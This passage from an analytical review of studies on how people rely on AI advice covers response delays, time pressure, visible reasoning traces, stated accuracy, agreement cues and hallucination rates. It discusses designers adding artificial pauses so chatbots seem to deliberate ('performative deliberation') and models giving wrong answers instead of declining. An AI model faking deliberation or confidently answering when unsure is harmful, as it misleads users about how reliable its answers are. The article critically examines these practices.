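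The researchers then simulated teams by combining the participants' individual responses. When the assistant was wrong, simulated teams of eight reached 74.1% accuracy with the fast assistant and 100% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues argue that people's errors were less alike with the slow assistant, so they cancelled out. But if eight people were each right 61.1% of the time, their errors were independent, and ties were broken at random, a simple majority vote would be right only about 73% of the time. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the simulation's use of response times to weight the answers. The 11.7 million simulated decisions all come from the same 17 people, so they add little certainty about how other people would behave.

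The experiment was designed mainly to test whether brain recordings could correct people's mistakes. When the fast assistant was wrong, a program that classified objects from participants' brain activity was right 70.1% of the time, while participants' own responses were right 50.2% of the time. This could mean that people sometimes perceived the object correctly but followed the assistant anyway. But the program selected the response times and parts of the session where brain signals were easiest to separate, so the two percentages may not cover the same trials.

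### Less time to think

Researchers can also study thinking time by limiting how long people have to decide, without changing the system's speed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this with 28 experts who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests can miss a mutation when a sample contains too few tumour cells.

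The experts first assessed 20 images alone. At least two weeks later, they assessed them again with estimates from an AI. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working program that detected cells accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the rest.

The mean weight on the AI's advice was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Rosbach and colleagues did not use the standard weight on advice. They used a version that always falls between 0 and 1:

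normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This formula treats any change between the two estimates as a response to the advice, even a change away from it. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the expert's final estimate is 30%. The standard weight is −0.5 because the expert moved away from the advice, but the normalised weight is 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25.

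The two-week gap makes this problem worse. An expert who ignored the AI could still give a slightly different estimate the second time. If the estimate changed from 40% to 45% while the AI suggested 60%, the normalised weight would again be 0.25. Time pressure raised the average error of unaided estimates from 13.55 to 15.29 percentage points, so it may also have made estimates less consistent. Some of the increase from 0.48 to 0.54 could therefore reflect inconsistency instead of greater reliance.

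Rosbach and colleagues also used regression to estimate how much the experts' final answers depended on the AI and on their own first estimates. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports the first result but has a similar weakness. If time pressure made the first estimates less consistent, they would predict the final answers less well, and some of their influence could show up in the regression as the AI's.

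People gave the advice more weight but did not accept wrong advice more often. The researchers counted how often an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold, used for one kind of genetic test, but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw an incorrect AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. Both totals include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the share of wrong advice that overturned a correct judgement must have been higher.

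In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.79 percentage points with the countdown and 19.42 without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made the mistakes more severe but not more frequent. But with only 19 cases in each group and widely varying errors, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

If less time makes people rely more on an AI, more time should make them rely on it less. That would explain why people in Park's studies used bad algorithms less, but not why they used good ones more. Thinking time could explain both only if it helped people tell good advice from bad. The pathology study offers little evidence that it does. Experts using the AI had an average error of 11.74 points without the countdown and 12.23 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

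Results from other studies of time pressure are also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite some in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and others in which it reduced reliance. They add that a countdown for each image differs from the pressure of a normal working day, which comes mainly from the number of cases waiting.

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) studied how people use an algorithm's advice to serve arriving customers. The experiment had roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*. The researchers varied both the quality of the algorithm and the workload. Participants were more willing to use the advice when the algorithm was better and when the workload was higher. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better one made higher-quality recommendations, and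 those with the worse one made slightly lower-quality ones.

The results of *Algorithm Reliance* support the idea that people rely on advice more when they have less time. They also show that people can respond to an algorithm's quality and still lose something by using a poor one. Testing whether pressure makes people worse at telling the better algorithm from the worse one would require comparing how much a higher workload increased the use of each. If use of both rose by the same amount, people would be relying on the algorithms more, with no change in their ability to tell them apart.

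It may also matter whether people get the extra time before or after they see the advice. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP (2026)*, participants stated a belief, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their belief. People who spent longer on their first answer were no more likely to change it, and did not change it by more. Those who spent longer after seeing the recommendation were more likely to change their answer and changed it by more. But the extra time may not have caused the changes, because deciding how far to move an answer and then moving it also takes time.

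A slow system gives people time to form their own view before the advice arrives, but they cannot yet examine its answer. An experiment could show one group the advice immediately and make them wait before responding, which would give them time to think without making the system look slow. A second group could do an unrelated task while a slow system prepared its answer, so that they noticed the delay but had little chance to think about the problem. Both groups would receive some right and some wrong advice. Thinking time should help the first group reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. If people treat the delay as a signal about the system, it should mainly change how much advice the second group accepts overall.

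## Chatbots that pause before answering

People in the forecasting studies had little reason to think that a statistical model needed ten seconds to combine a few numbers. A language model, however, sometimes does give a better answer when it spends longer computing it. Chatbot companies now offer quick modes alongside slower "thinking" modes, in which a reasoning model generates intermediate text before it answers.

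Delay can be a valid cue that a chatbot's answer is more likely to be right. Suppose a quick mode gets 70% of a set of questions right and a slow mode gets 90% of them right. A user who cannot tell which mode produced an answer would be right to trust the slow answers more. But this works only when the mode causes the delay, because a busy server also slows answers without improving them. Within a single mode, slowness may even be a bad sign, because harder questions tend to take longer and the model probably gets more of them wrong.

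*Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, an article from New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, points out that people increasingly have to choose between fast and slow models without guidance on what the choice means for them.

### Two, nine or twenty seconds

Most chatbots display an answer gradually, as the model generates it. Researchers therefore usually measure response latency as the time to first token, the interval between sending a request and seeing the first word or piece of a word. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) varied this interval in an experiment with 240 adults in the United States who used AI assistants at least once a month.

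Participants chatted with GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. The researchers' server held back each answer until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, then released it at a steady 25 tokens per second. Each participant experienced one of the three delays. While waiting, they saw a pulsing cursor but no message suggesting that the model was thinking.

Some participants did three creation tasks, such as writing a slogan for an online platform or filling in the missing part of an article. The others did three advice tasks, such as reviewing a memo that compared two job options or improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. Everyone then rated the chatbot's answers as a whole on seven scales from 1 to 7.

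The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 after 2-second delays, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Both slower groups differed significantly from the fastest one, but not from each other. The average rating for usefulness was significantly higher at 9 seconds (6.44) than at 2 seconds (6.19), and no other pair of delays differed significantly. The significant differences were all small, about 0.3 standard deviations.

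Delay had no statistically significant effect on the other five ratings, which covered clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trustworthiness and whether the answers met expectations. Testing seven ratings also makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. Under a strict correction for this, the effect on usefulness would no longer be significant and the effect on thoughtfulness would be borderline.

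Delay had no significant effect on participants' logged behavior either. They sent more prompts in creation tasks (6.2 on average) than in advice tasks (5.1), but about as many after long waits as after short ones. About 90% of participants copied some of the chatbot's text, and delay had no detectable effect on copying. Participants also reported similar effort and frustration at all three speeds.

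### How people explained the wait

Many participants did not notice the delay. When Tan and colleagues asked whether they had noticed one, about 27% of the 2-second group, 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group said yes. In the forecasting studies, by contrast, the researchers told participants about the delay.

Of the 140 people who had noticed a delay, 63 (45%) said it made little or no difference to them. Another 43 (31%) took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and some of them therefore expected a better answer. Twenty (14%) suspected a technical problem or an inefficient system, most often with the longest delay and in advice tasks.

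These accounts support the idea that some people read a pause as deliberation, but the 43 who did so were only 18% of all participants. Tan and colleagues also did not test whether those 43 people gave the higher ratings for thoughtfulness. Only five people said they used the wait to plan or reread, so there is little sign that giving participants extra time to think explains the higher ratings.

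### Two mistakes in retellings of the study

Other writers have described the results as evidence that slow chatbots gain trust. The technology writer Elgan (2026), in *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"*, wrote that the researchers wanted slow responses "to make people trust the answer more". But when participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant", delay did not significantly change their answers, and the group averages ranged from 5.80 to 6.19. With only about 80 people at each delay, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point, so it does not establish that delay has no effect on trust.

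The groups all used GPT-4o but read different answers, because the model generated each one live in response to what the participant had typed. The second mistake is to say that the answers were identical across conditions, as Washington Square News, NYU's student newspaper, reported.

Random assignment should even out most differences between the texts, but the delay might have changed what people typed. Twelve participants said they had adapted to the wait, for example by putting more information into each prompt, and seven of them were in the 20-second group. Fuller prompts can lead to better answers, so some of the higher ratings could reflect answers that were actually better.

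The researchers also excluded 63 people, about a fifth of those who otherwise qualified, because their typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. The limit was 2.4 seconds for the 2-second group and 24 seconds for the 20-second group, so an extra half-second from a poor internet connection would disqualify someone from the first group but not the second. Tan and colleagues do not report how many of the 63 came from each group. If most came from the 2-second group, the people who remained in it may have differed from the other participants in more than how long they waited.

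The experiment also could not measure how often people accepted wrong advice, because tasks such as writing a slogan or giving a friend career advice have no single right answer. Copying text is a form of reliance, but someone may copy a draft to fix it.

### The same answer, shown at once or gradually

The French website where visitors vote between two chatbots showed some identical answers at different speeds. To save money, the site kept some answers and reused them when another visitor asked the same model the same question. A random draw decided whether the visitor saw a stored answer or a new one. The site's developers meant to display stored answers gradually, but a software flaw made them appear almost at once. The median stored answer took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new one.

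Chen and colleagues compared votes on 265 texts that had been shown both gradually and all at once. The texts won 57% of the votes that picked a winner when they appeared gradually, but only 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also less likely to call a text complete, and more likely to call it superficial or incorrect, when it appeared at once. Using the random draw, the researchers estimated that instant display lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points.

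This effect is much larger than the one in the laboratory, but waiting alone does not explain it. A gradual display gives people time to follow the text and also looks like work in progress, and Chen and colleagues cannot tell which of these mattered. Many of the questions were also short ones that many visitors had asked, such as the capital of France. Longer waits gave gradually displayed answers no detectable advantage on the site, and in the laboratory a 20-second wait had no more benefit than a 9-second one. Both studies could therefore mean that people mark down answers that seem to take no effort but give little extra credit for a long wait.

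Speed can also make a good impression by suggesting confidence. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes research by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which participants watched people or AI systems make decisions and judged both to be more confident when they responded quickly. This is compatible with the results for thoughtfulness, since someone can seem both sure of an answer and careless about it. Which impression matters more for trust may depend on whether users want certainty or care.

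In one experiment that did include false information, researchers at Penn State had 477 people use a health chatbot that claimed, for example, that ginger could outperform chemotherapy. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*, people trusted its answers more, even false ones, when it made small talk, remembered details and typed gradually than when it gave instant, impersonal replies. The friendly version combined all of these features, so the result does not show that slower typing alone makes people believe false claims.

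### Reasoning on display

When a chatbot pauses, users have to guess what it is doing. Reasoning models can appear to show them through intermediate text, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, which often reads like a person working through a problem. Some products show users this text, while others show a summary or brief labels such as "analysing". What users see may not accurately represent how the model reached its answer.

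In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot's written rationales affect people who are checking facts. They gave 68 participants six questions each, with a chatbot's answer and rationale for every question. Half of the rationales contained an error. The researchers also varied whether the rationale ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. Some participants saw the rationale with the answer, others saw it after a short delay, and the rest had to click a button to see it.

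Participants accepted 94% of answers with a correct rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. They accepted 96% when the rationale ended with a sentence expressing confidence, 84% when it ended with one expressing doubt and 91% when it had neither, even though these sentences carried no information about whether the answer was right.

The timing of the rationale made no significant difference to acceptance, which was 95% with a delay, 89% without one and 88% when people had to click. With only about 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also delayed only the rationale, by an amount that depended on its length, so it did not test a pause before the answer.

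People were less likely to accept answers with flawed rationales, and may therefore have rejected some correct ones. In Sun and colleagues' example, the chatbot correctly concludes that Miami is not on the American West Coast, even though its rationale places Miami in California. Someone who rejected that answer because of the rationale would be underrelying on the chatbot. The experiment shows that people read the reasoning and react to its mistakes, but not that doing so protects them from wrong answers.

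*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who could not easily check the answers they were given. Secondary-school graduates judged the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw different material with the answers.

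The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the overall accuracy that Palod and colleagues report, using the fact that half the answers were wrong.

| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
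| Explanation arguing that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but the figures only partly support this. Compared with showing nothing, showing full traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2. False trust, which the researchers measured as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lower with traces (42%) than with nothing (47%).

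With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, a difference of 10 points either way could be due to chance, so the experiment cannot rule out that traces increase overreliance. Participants with full traces still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Summaries, which several major companies show instead of full traces, made little difference to either figure.

### The case against visible reasoning

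Clear evidence is lacking, and whether companies should show reasoning at all is still disputed. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that people mistake the form of reasoning for understanding. A phrase such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resembles what a person would write after changing their mind, so it encourages users to think the system has a mind that can judge and reconsider.

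Lack and colleagues argue that regarding a system as a thinking being does not by itself make people defer to it. People regard each other as thinking beings but do not trust just anyone to calculate a drug dose. To defer, they must also believe that the system knows better than they do. According to Lack and colleagues, this belief comes from long-standing ideas about machines as objective and precise, together with claims that AI outperforms experts. Visible reasoning then makes the system look like an expert who has thought the matter through, and users may accept its judgement in place of their own.

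In one example from earlier research on clinical AI, an explanation contradicted known medical facts. Some participants concluded that the model must know something they did not, when the mistake should have lowered their confidence in it.

This example shows that the problem can happen, but not how often. The paper is a conceptual argument with no new experiment. Sun and colleagues' participants often used the rationale to look for errors instead, and lost trust when it contradicted the answer. Perhaps visible reasoning helps people who know enough to check it and misleads those who do not. Palod and colleagues' results do not clearly support the claim that it misleads the second group, since people who could not easily solve the problems accepted more right answers when they saw the full reasoning.

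Lack and colleagues go further, arguing that users might still accept a wrong answer even if the displayed reasoning accurately showed how the model reached it. They recommend discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their answers, while keeping chains of thought as a technical method for improving accuracy. Without those reasons, knowledgeable users would lose a chance to spot errors, so the value of the recommendation depends on how many users can spot them.

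### Why slow forecasts and slow chatbots got different reactions

The simplest way to reconcile the chatbot results with the penalty for slow forecasts is that the researchers asked different questions. Efendić and colleagues mainly asked how accurate forecasts were, while Tan and colleagues asked how thoughtful answers were. Thoughtfulness is closer to effort than to accuracy. Participants in the forecasting research also thought slow algorithms had made more effort, but did not take that effort as a sign of accuracy. People might therefore think a slow chatbot is thoughtful without thinking it is more likely to be right.

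This explanation fits both sets of results, but none of these researchers measured both perceived effort and perceived accuracy for the same chatbot answers. The explanation also doesn't account for the higher usefulness ratings at 9 seconds, if that effect is real.

Perceived difficulty may explain part of the difference, because people might think writing and giving advice are harder for a chatbot than forecasting is for a statistical model. Efendić and colleagues tested the role of perceived difficulty in forecasts, but Tan and colleagues did not ask participants how hard they thought the tasks were for GPT-4o. They did compare creation with advice, and found no significant difference in how delay affected the ratings.

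A third possibility is that people treat a chatbot more like a colleague than like a statistical program. People in the forecasting studies gave slow colleagues more credit, and the comments about the AI "thinking" fit this idea. None of these studies tested it directly by giving people the same answers after the same delays and changing only whether they believed that a chatbot or a statistical program had produced them.

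The length of the wait is less likely to explain the difference, because response times in the football study with a bonus were close to the 2-second and 9-second delays that produced the opposite pattern with a chatbot. But the chatbot users actually had to wait, which could matter. Being able to compare speeds cannot fully explain the difference either, because slow forecasts also fared worse when each person saw only one speed.

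### Adding delay on purpose

Tan and colleagues describe latency as something designers can adjust, and suggest that developers of writing or research assistants might delay some answers even when the model could reply sooner. They also suggest matching the delay to the task, so that a simple question might get a quick answer and a difficult decision a slower one that encourages the user to reflect.

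Tan and colleagues recognise that these pauses could mislead people. Users cannot see how long the model needed, so a designer can make a system appear to deliberate when it is only waiting. Other researchers call this performative deliberation. Tan and colleagues consider it close to what earlier writers called benevolent deception, in which designers mislead users for the users' own good. They worry that novices would be more likely than experts to overtrust slow answers. Tan gave Washington Square News a less benevolent example, in which a designer slows a model down to make it seem more powerful than it is.

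Elgan considers it unethical to make chatbots pause before answering. He thinks researchers who discover that people hold a false belief about AI should correct it, and designers should not exploit it to make users happier. He wants chatbots to answer as fast as possible, because they are tools. His objection does not depend on his mistaken account of the trust result, since faking deliberation would be deceptive even if users only thought the answer was more thoughtful.

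Artificial delay would also make response time, which is sometimes a useful cue, less reliable. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers in a quick mode that is right 70% of the time and 100 in a slow mode that is right 90% of the time. If the company delays half of the quick answers, users see 150 slow answers, of which 125 are right, so the accuracy of slow answers falls from 90% to 83%. If it delays all the quick answers, every answer looks slow and users can learn nothing from the timing.

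The commercial case for delay is weak as well. On the French website, each doubling of the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%, and most of the loss came in the slowest fifth of conversations. In a large collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues also found that slower replies made people less likely to continue. They advise against adding delay to make answers seem more thoughtful. They suggest testing whether companies should display stored answers at a readable pace, but add that researchers would need to find out whether this helps users or only improves their opinion of the answer.

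Tan and colleagues propose telling users when a company has chosen the pace to influence how they interpret an answer, or letting users control the pace. A company that only wanted to give people time to think would lose little by doing either, but one that wanted its chatbot to seem more thoughtful would lose more, because users who knew the pause was artificial would have less reason to take it as a sign of thought.

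## What people are told about accuracy and what they see

Users learn how fast a system replies only once they start using it. By then they may already have an opinion of it from an advertisement, a news report, a league table or a colleague. This reputation is another cue to how accurate its answers will be.

Reputation is easiest to study when it is expressed as a number. Stated accuracy is the success rate users are told, and observed accuracy is the success rate they see. The two can differ widely because a system may do better on the cases its makers tested than on those its users give it.

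### Predicting second dates

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments, with 3,793 people from Mechanical Turk, that compared the influence of a model's stated accuracy with that of the accuracy people observed. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants read what one dater valued in a partner and how that dater had rated the other person, then predicted whether the dater wanted to see the other person again. They could change their prediction after seeing a model's.

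In the first experiment, which had 1,994 participants, the researchers told some people that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large data set of speed-daters. They told the rest nothing about its accuracy. After 20 predictions, everyone saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. They then made 20 more predictions.

The stated accuracies were all true. Yin and colleagues had built four models with those accuracies on 500 other speed-daters, and all four made the same predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment. Participants therefore received the same advice with very different descriptions of its source. Even a true accuracy figure can be a poor guide to how well a model will do on a particular user's cases.

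Before the feedback screen, people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people who had been told 60%, 70% or nothing. Differences between groups within each of these two sets were mostly too small to detect, so saying nothing about accuracy had much the same effect as claiming 60% or 70%.

Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching rates before the feedback screen and 1.4% after it. Its share of the variation in self-reported trust fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. Seeing one summary of 20 predictions thus removed most, but not all, of the influence of stated accuracy. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer did not detectably change how often they followed the model.

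The other two experiments conflict on whether a claim of high accuracy still influences people after they see the model perform badly. In the second, 757 people heard that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, then saw that it had been right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. After a perfect record, people who had heard 90% followed the model more than those who had heard 60%. After a 55% record, the claim made no detectable difference. But in the third experiment, with 1,042 people, the claim made a difference even after a 55% record.

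Yin and colleagues attribute this to the wider gap between the claimed accuracies in the third experiment, 50% and 90%. Participants may also have taken the 50% claim as a reason to ignore the model, since a model that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions is no better than a coin toss.

Even a small sample of 20 predictions can be enough to discredit a claim about accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so someone who is told 90% and then sees 80% has little reason to reject the claim. The same model would get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 such sets, so someone who sees 55% should conclude that the claim does not hold for these cases. The first two experiments broadly fit this pattern.

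A short record can also make a good model look worse than it is. A model that is right 80% of the time would get 14 or fewer out of 20 right about one time in five, and its users might give up on it because of bad luck. The problem is greater in ordinary use, where people may judge a chatbot from a single answer.

After the feedback, agreement with the model rose in all ten groups of the first experiment, even among people who had been told the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest that people mainly compared the model with themselves, and followed it more when they learned it was better. The one exception in the second experiment was people who had been told 90% and then saw 55%. They did not reliably follow the model more, even when they had done worse than it had.

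Exaggerated claims may have improved decisions in the first experiment, because nearly everyone was less accurate than the model and following it more often would usually have helped. But Yin and colleagues did not report separately how often people switched to the model's predictions when they were right and when they were wrong, so we can't tell how much of the extra reliance was overreliance.

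### Adding confidence scores

Some systems attach a confidence score to each answer, which is their own estimate of the chance that the answer is right. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested how people use these scores when they also know the system's overall accuracy. They gave 1,224 people the speed-dating task and varied whether the confidence scores were low (0.5 to 0.8) or high (0.8 to 1), whether the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and whether the model was right on 55% or 95% of the first 20 dates.

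Before people saw the model's record, high confidence scores made them think its predictions were more likely to be right. The increase was 7.2 percentage points among people who later saw their model get 55% of its predictions right. Confidence had no reliable effect on whether people followed the predictions. Among the people with the 55% model, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased belief in the predictions by only 2.7 points, but it increased how often people switched to the model's prediction by 5.5 points.

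The table gives the effects after people had seen the record, in standard deviations.

| Measure | High confidence scores | High stated accuracy | High observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions are right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Final agreement with the model | None detected | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the model's answer | None detected | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | None detected | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

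The model's record had by far the largest effect on switching. Stated accuracy had some influence, mainly when the record was good, as Yin and colleagues also found.

If the researchers had asked only how likely each prediction was to be right, they would have concluded that confidence scores matter most. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants used the score as an anchor, because they had just read a number between 0 and 1 and then had to give their own estimate on the same scale. People may also treat a track record as a fact and a confidence score as only an estimate.

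The experiment compared people who saw only high confidence scores with people who saw only low ones, so it does not show that people ignore the scores. It did not test whether someone using a single model follows predictions with higher scores more often, which is the main purpose of the scores. Unlike a model's overall accuracy, which is the same for every answer, a valid confidence score can help a user pick out the wrong ones. Confidence was fairly strongly correlated with being right in one of the four models that Rechkemmer and Yin used (r = 0.64) and weakly correlated in the other three (r = 0.18 to 0.28).

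### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

Many users have neither a stated accuracy nor a track record by which to judge a model. A recruiter may wait years to learn whether an algorithm was right about a candidate, and will never learn how the rejected candidates would have done. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, proposed that people in this position judge a model by how often it agrees with them on questions they feel sure about.

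The researchers first ran a pilot study to find speed dates whose outcomes people felt confident predicting, whether or not their predictions were right. They then showed 301 new participants 20 of these dates, along with predictions from one of three models. The majority view in the pilot had been right on 14 of the 20. Each model was also right on 14, but not always the same 14.

| Predictions matching the majority view | Right where the majority was right | Right where the majority was wrong | Total right |
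|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 14 |
| 14 of 20 | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 14 |
| 8 of 20 | 8 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 14 |

Someone who shared the majority view and assumed it was correct would think the models were 100%, 70% and 40% accurate, when all three were 70% accurate. They would also like the model that seemed 40% accurate least, though only that model could have corrected all of their mistakes.

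The rule can even favour a less accurate model. Imagine a fourth model that is right on 18 of the 20 dates, including all 6 that the majority got wrong. It matches the majority on only 12 dates, so it appears 60% accurate, while the first model, which is right on 14, appears perfect.

Agreement is a better guide when people and models make different mistakes. Write q for the chance that a person is right and p for the chance that the model is right. On a question with two options, if their errors are independent, they agree with probability

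agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a person is right 90% of the time when sure, a model that is 90% accurate will agree with those answers 82% of the time, and one that is 60% accurate will agree 58% of the time. In this case, more agreement indicates a better model. But if the person's confident answers are no better than guesses, agreement will be 50% however good the model is. And if the person and the model make the same mistakes, agreement makes the model look better than it is. This happens, for example, when a chatbot repeats a popular misconception to someone who believes it.

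Participants in the experiment did use agreement in this way. After the first 20 dates, they all saw the same predictions for 10 more, chosen because people felt unsure about them. Those whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answers more often than those whose model had agreed least, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought it was more accurate, reported more trust in it, and were more likely to end up with its answer when it was wrong. This is direct evidence that agreement on some questions can increase overreliance on the model for other questions.

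In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 dates, which was either 50% or 80%. People then relied more on the model when its accuracy was 80%, and its earlier agreement with them no longer had a detectable effect on reliance. An accuracy figure can therefore correct people's tendency to trust a model that agrees with them, provided the figure applies to the questions at hand.

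Here too, people's ratings of a model did not match how much they relied on it. Among people who learned that their model was 80% accurate, those who had often agreed with it rated it as more competent and reliable, but did not rely on it more. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves, and so followed it despite their lower opinion of it.

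A third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model where they felt sure made people rely on it less, but only if most of their agreement with it had also been on questions where they felt sure. If most of their agreement had been where they felt unsure, confident disagreement had no detectable effect. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they know little about a subject may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts the few things they do know. However, they had to leave out 94 of the 402 participants to make the amount of agreement similar across groups, which weakens the comparison because the remaining groups were no longer purely random.

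### Moral advice from an algorithm trained on criminals

People also hear where a system's judgement comes from, which ought to matter if the source is disreputable. For *Zombies in the Loop?* (2022), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this with 2,017 US residents in March 2021 and analysed the answers of the 1,593 who passed a comprehension question.

Participants imagined being a recruiter, a prosecutor or a health official who had to choose between a friend and a stranger. The recruiter, for instance, thought the stranger was better suited to a job but felt an obligation to the friend. An adviser then told participants either that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was unacceptable. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger), and the researchers counted anything below 50 as a decision for the friend.

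The five kinds of adviser differed in how the researchers described them. The last column of the table shows how much more the average preference leaned towards the friend when the adviser approved of favouring the friend than when the adviser objected.

| Adviser | Chose friend when adviser approved | Chose friend when adviser objected | Shift in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 43% | 23% | 16.0 |
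| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 34% | 20% | 12.8 |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 32% | 21% | 11.0 |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% | 17.5 |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% | 1.6 |

Participants disregarded advice from a convicted criminal, but when an algorithm said to imitate convicted criminals gave the advice, they followed it about as much as they followed an impartial person's. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people care little about whether an algorithm deserves their trust.

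The algorithm described as imitating criminals had 4.8 points more influence than the one described as imitating impartial people, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The bad description is therefore unlikely to have lowered the algorithm's influence by more than about 5 points. The evidence is weaker for the algorithm with an unknown basis. A similar calculation allows for a drop of more than 10 points, so people may care about secrecy more than the averages suggest.

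These comparisons are between separate studies, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or another. They tested even the convict and the algorithm imitating convicts in consecutive runs, and the convict's group included many more men. The difference between those two advisers remained large after the researchers adjusted for sex, age and attitudes to AI.

About a quarter of participants said they would have judged differently without the advice, while more than half thought most other participants would have. Krügel and colleagues take this as a sign that people underestimate how much advice affects them. But changing an algorithm's advice changed the share of people choosing the friend by only 11 to 21 percentage points. Although some individual changes could have cancelled out in these totals, participants may have been roughly right about themselves and overestimated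 how much the advice affected others.

The results seem to conflict with those of Yin and colleagues, whose participants did respond to what they were told about a model. One difference is that a percentage directly indicates how often to expect a right answer, whereas users told that an algorithm "imitates convicted criminals" have to work out how training on criminals' judgements would affect this piece of advice. Krügel and colleagues also suggest that people facing an uncomfortable choice welcomed advice that relieved them of it and assumed that the algorithm was sound. Because the dilemma had no agreed right answer, the study measured reliance rather than overreliance.

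### A model's rank and how often it guesses

People choosing a chatbot are more likely to know its brand or its place in a ranking than its accuracy on their kind of question. The experiments on speed-dating and moral advice did not vary brand or rank, so they do not show how strongly either affects reliance. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same right and wrong answers, telling each group that the answers came from a different model, and comparing how many wrong answers each group accepted.

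A highly ranked model may still give wrong answers to questions it could have declined. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models on an Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. It also runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which models can decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

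In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index but had a hallucination rate of 59%, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. The firm's October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored nine points below the model then in first place. Rates can also change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor.

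The 59% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of questions wrong, because it leaves out all the questions that the model answered correctly. The overall share of wrong answers is

share wrong = (1 − share right) × hallucination rate

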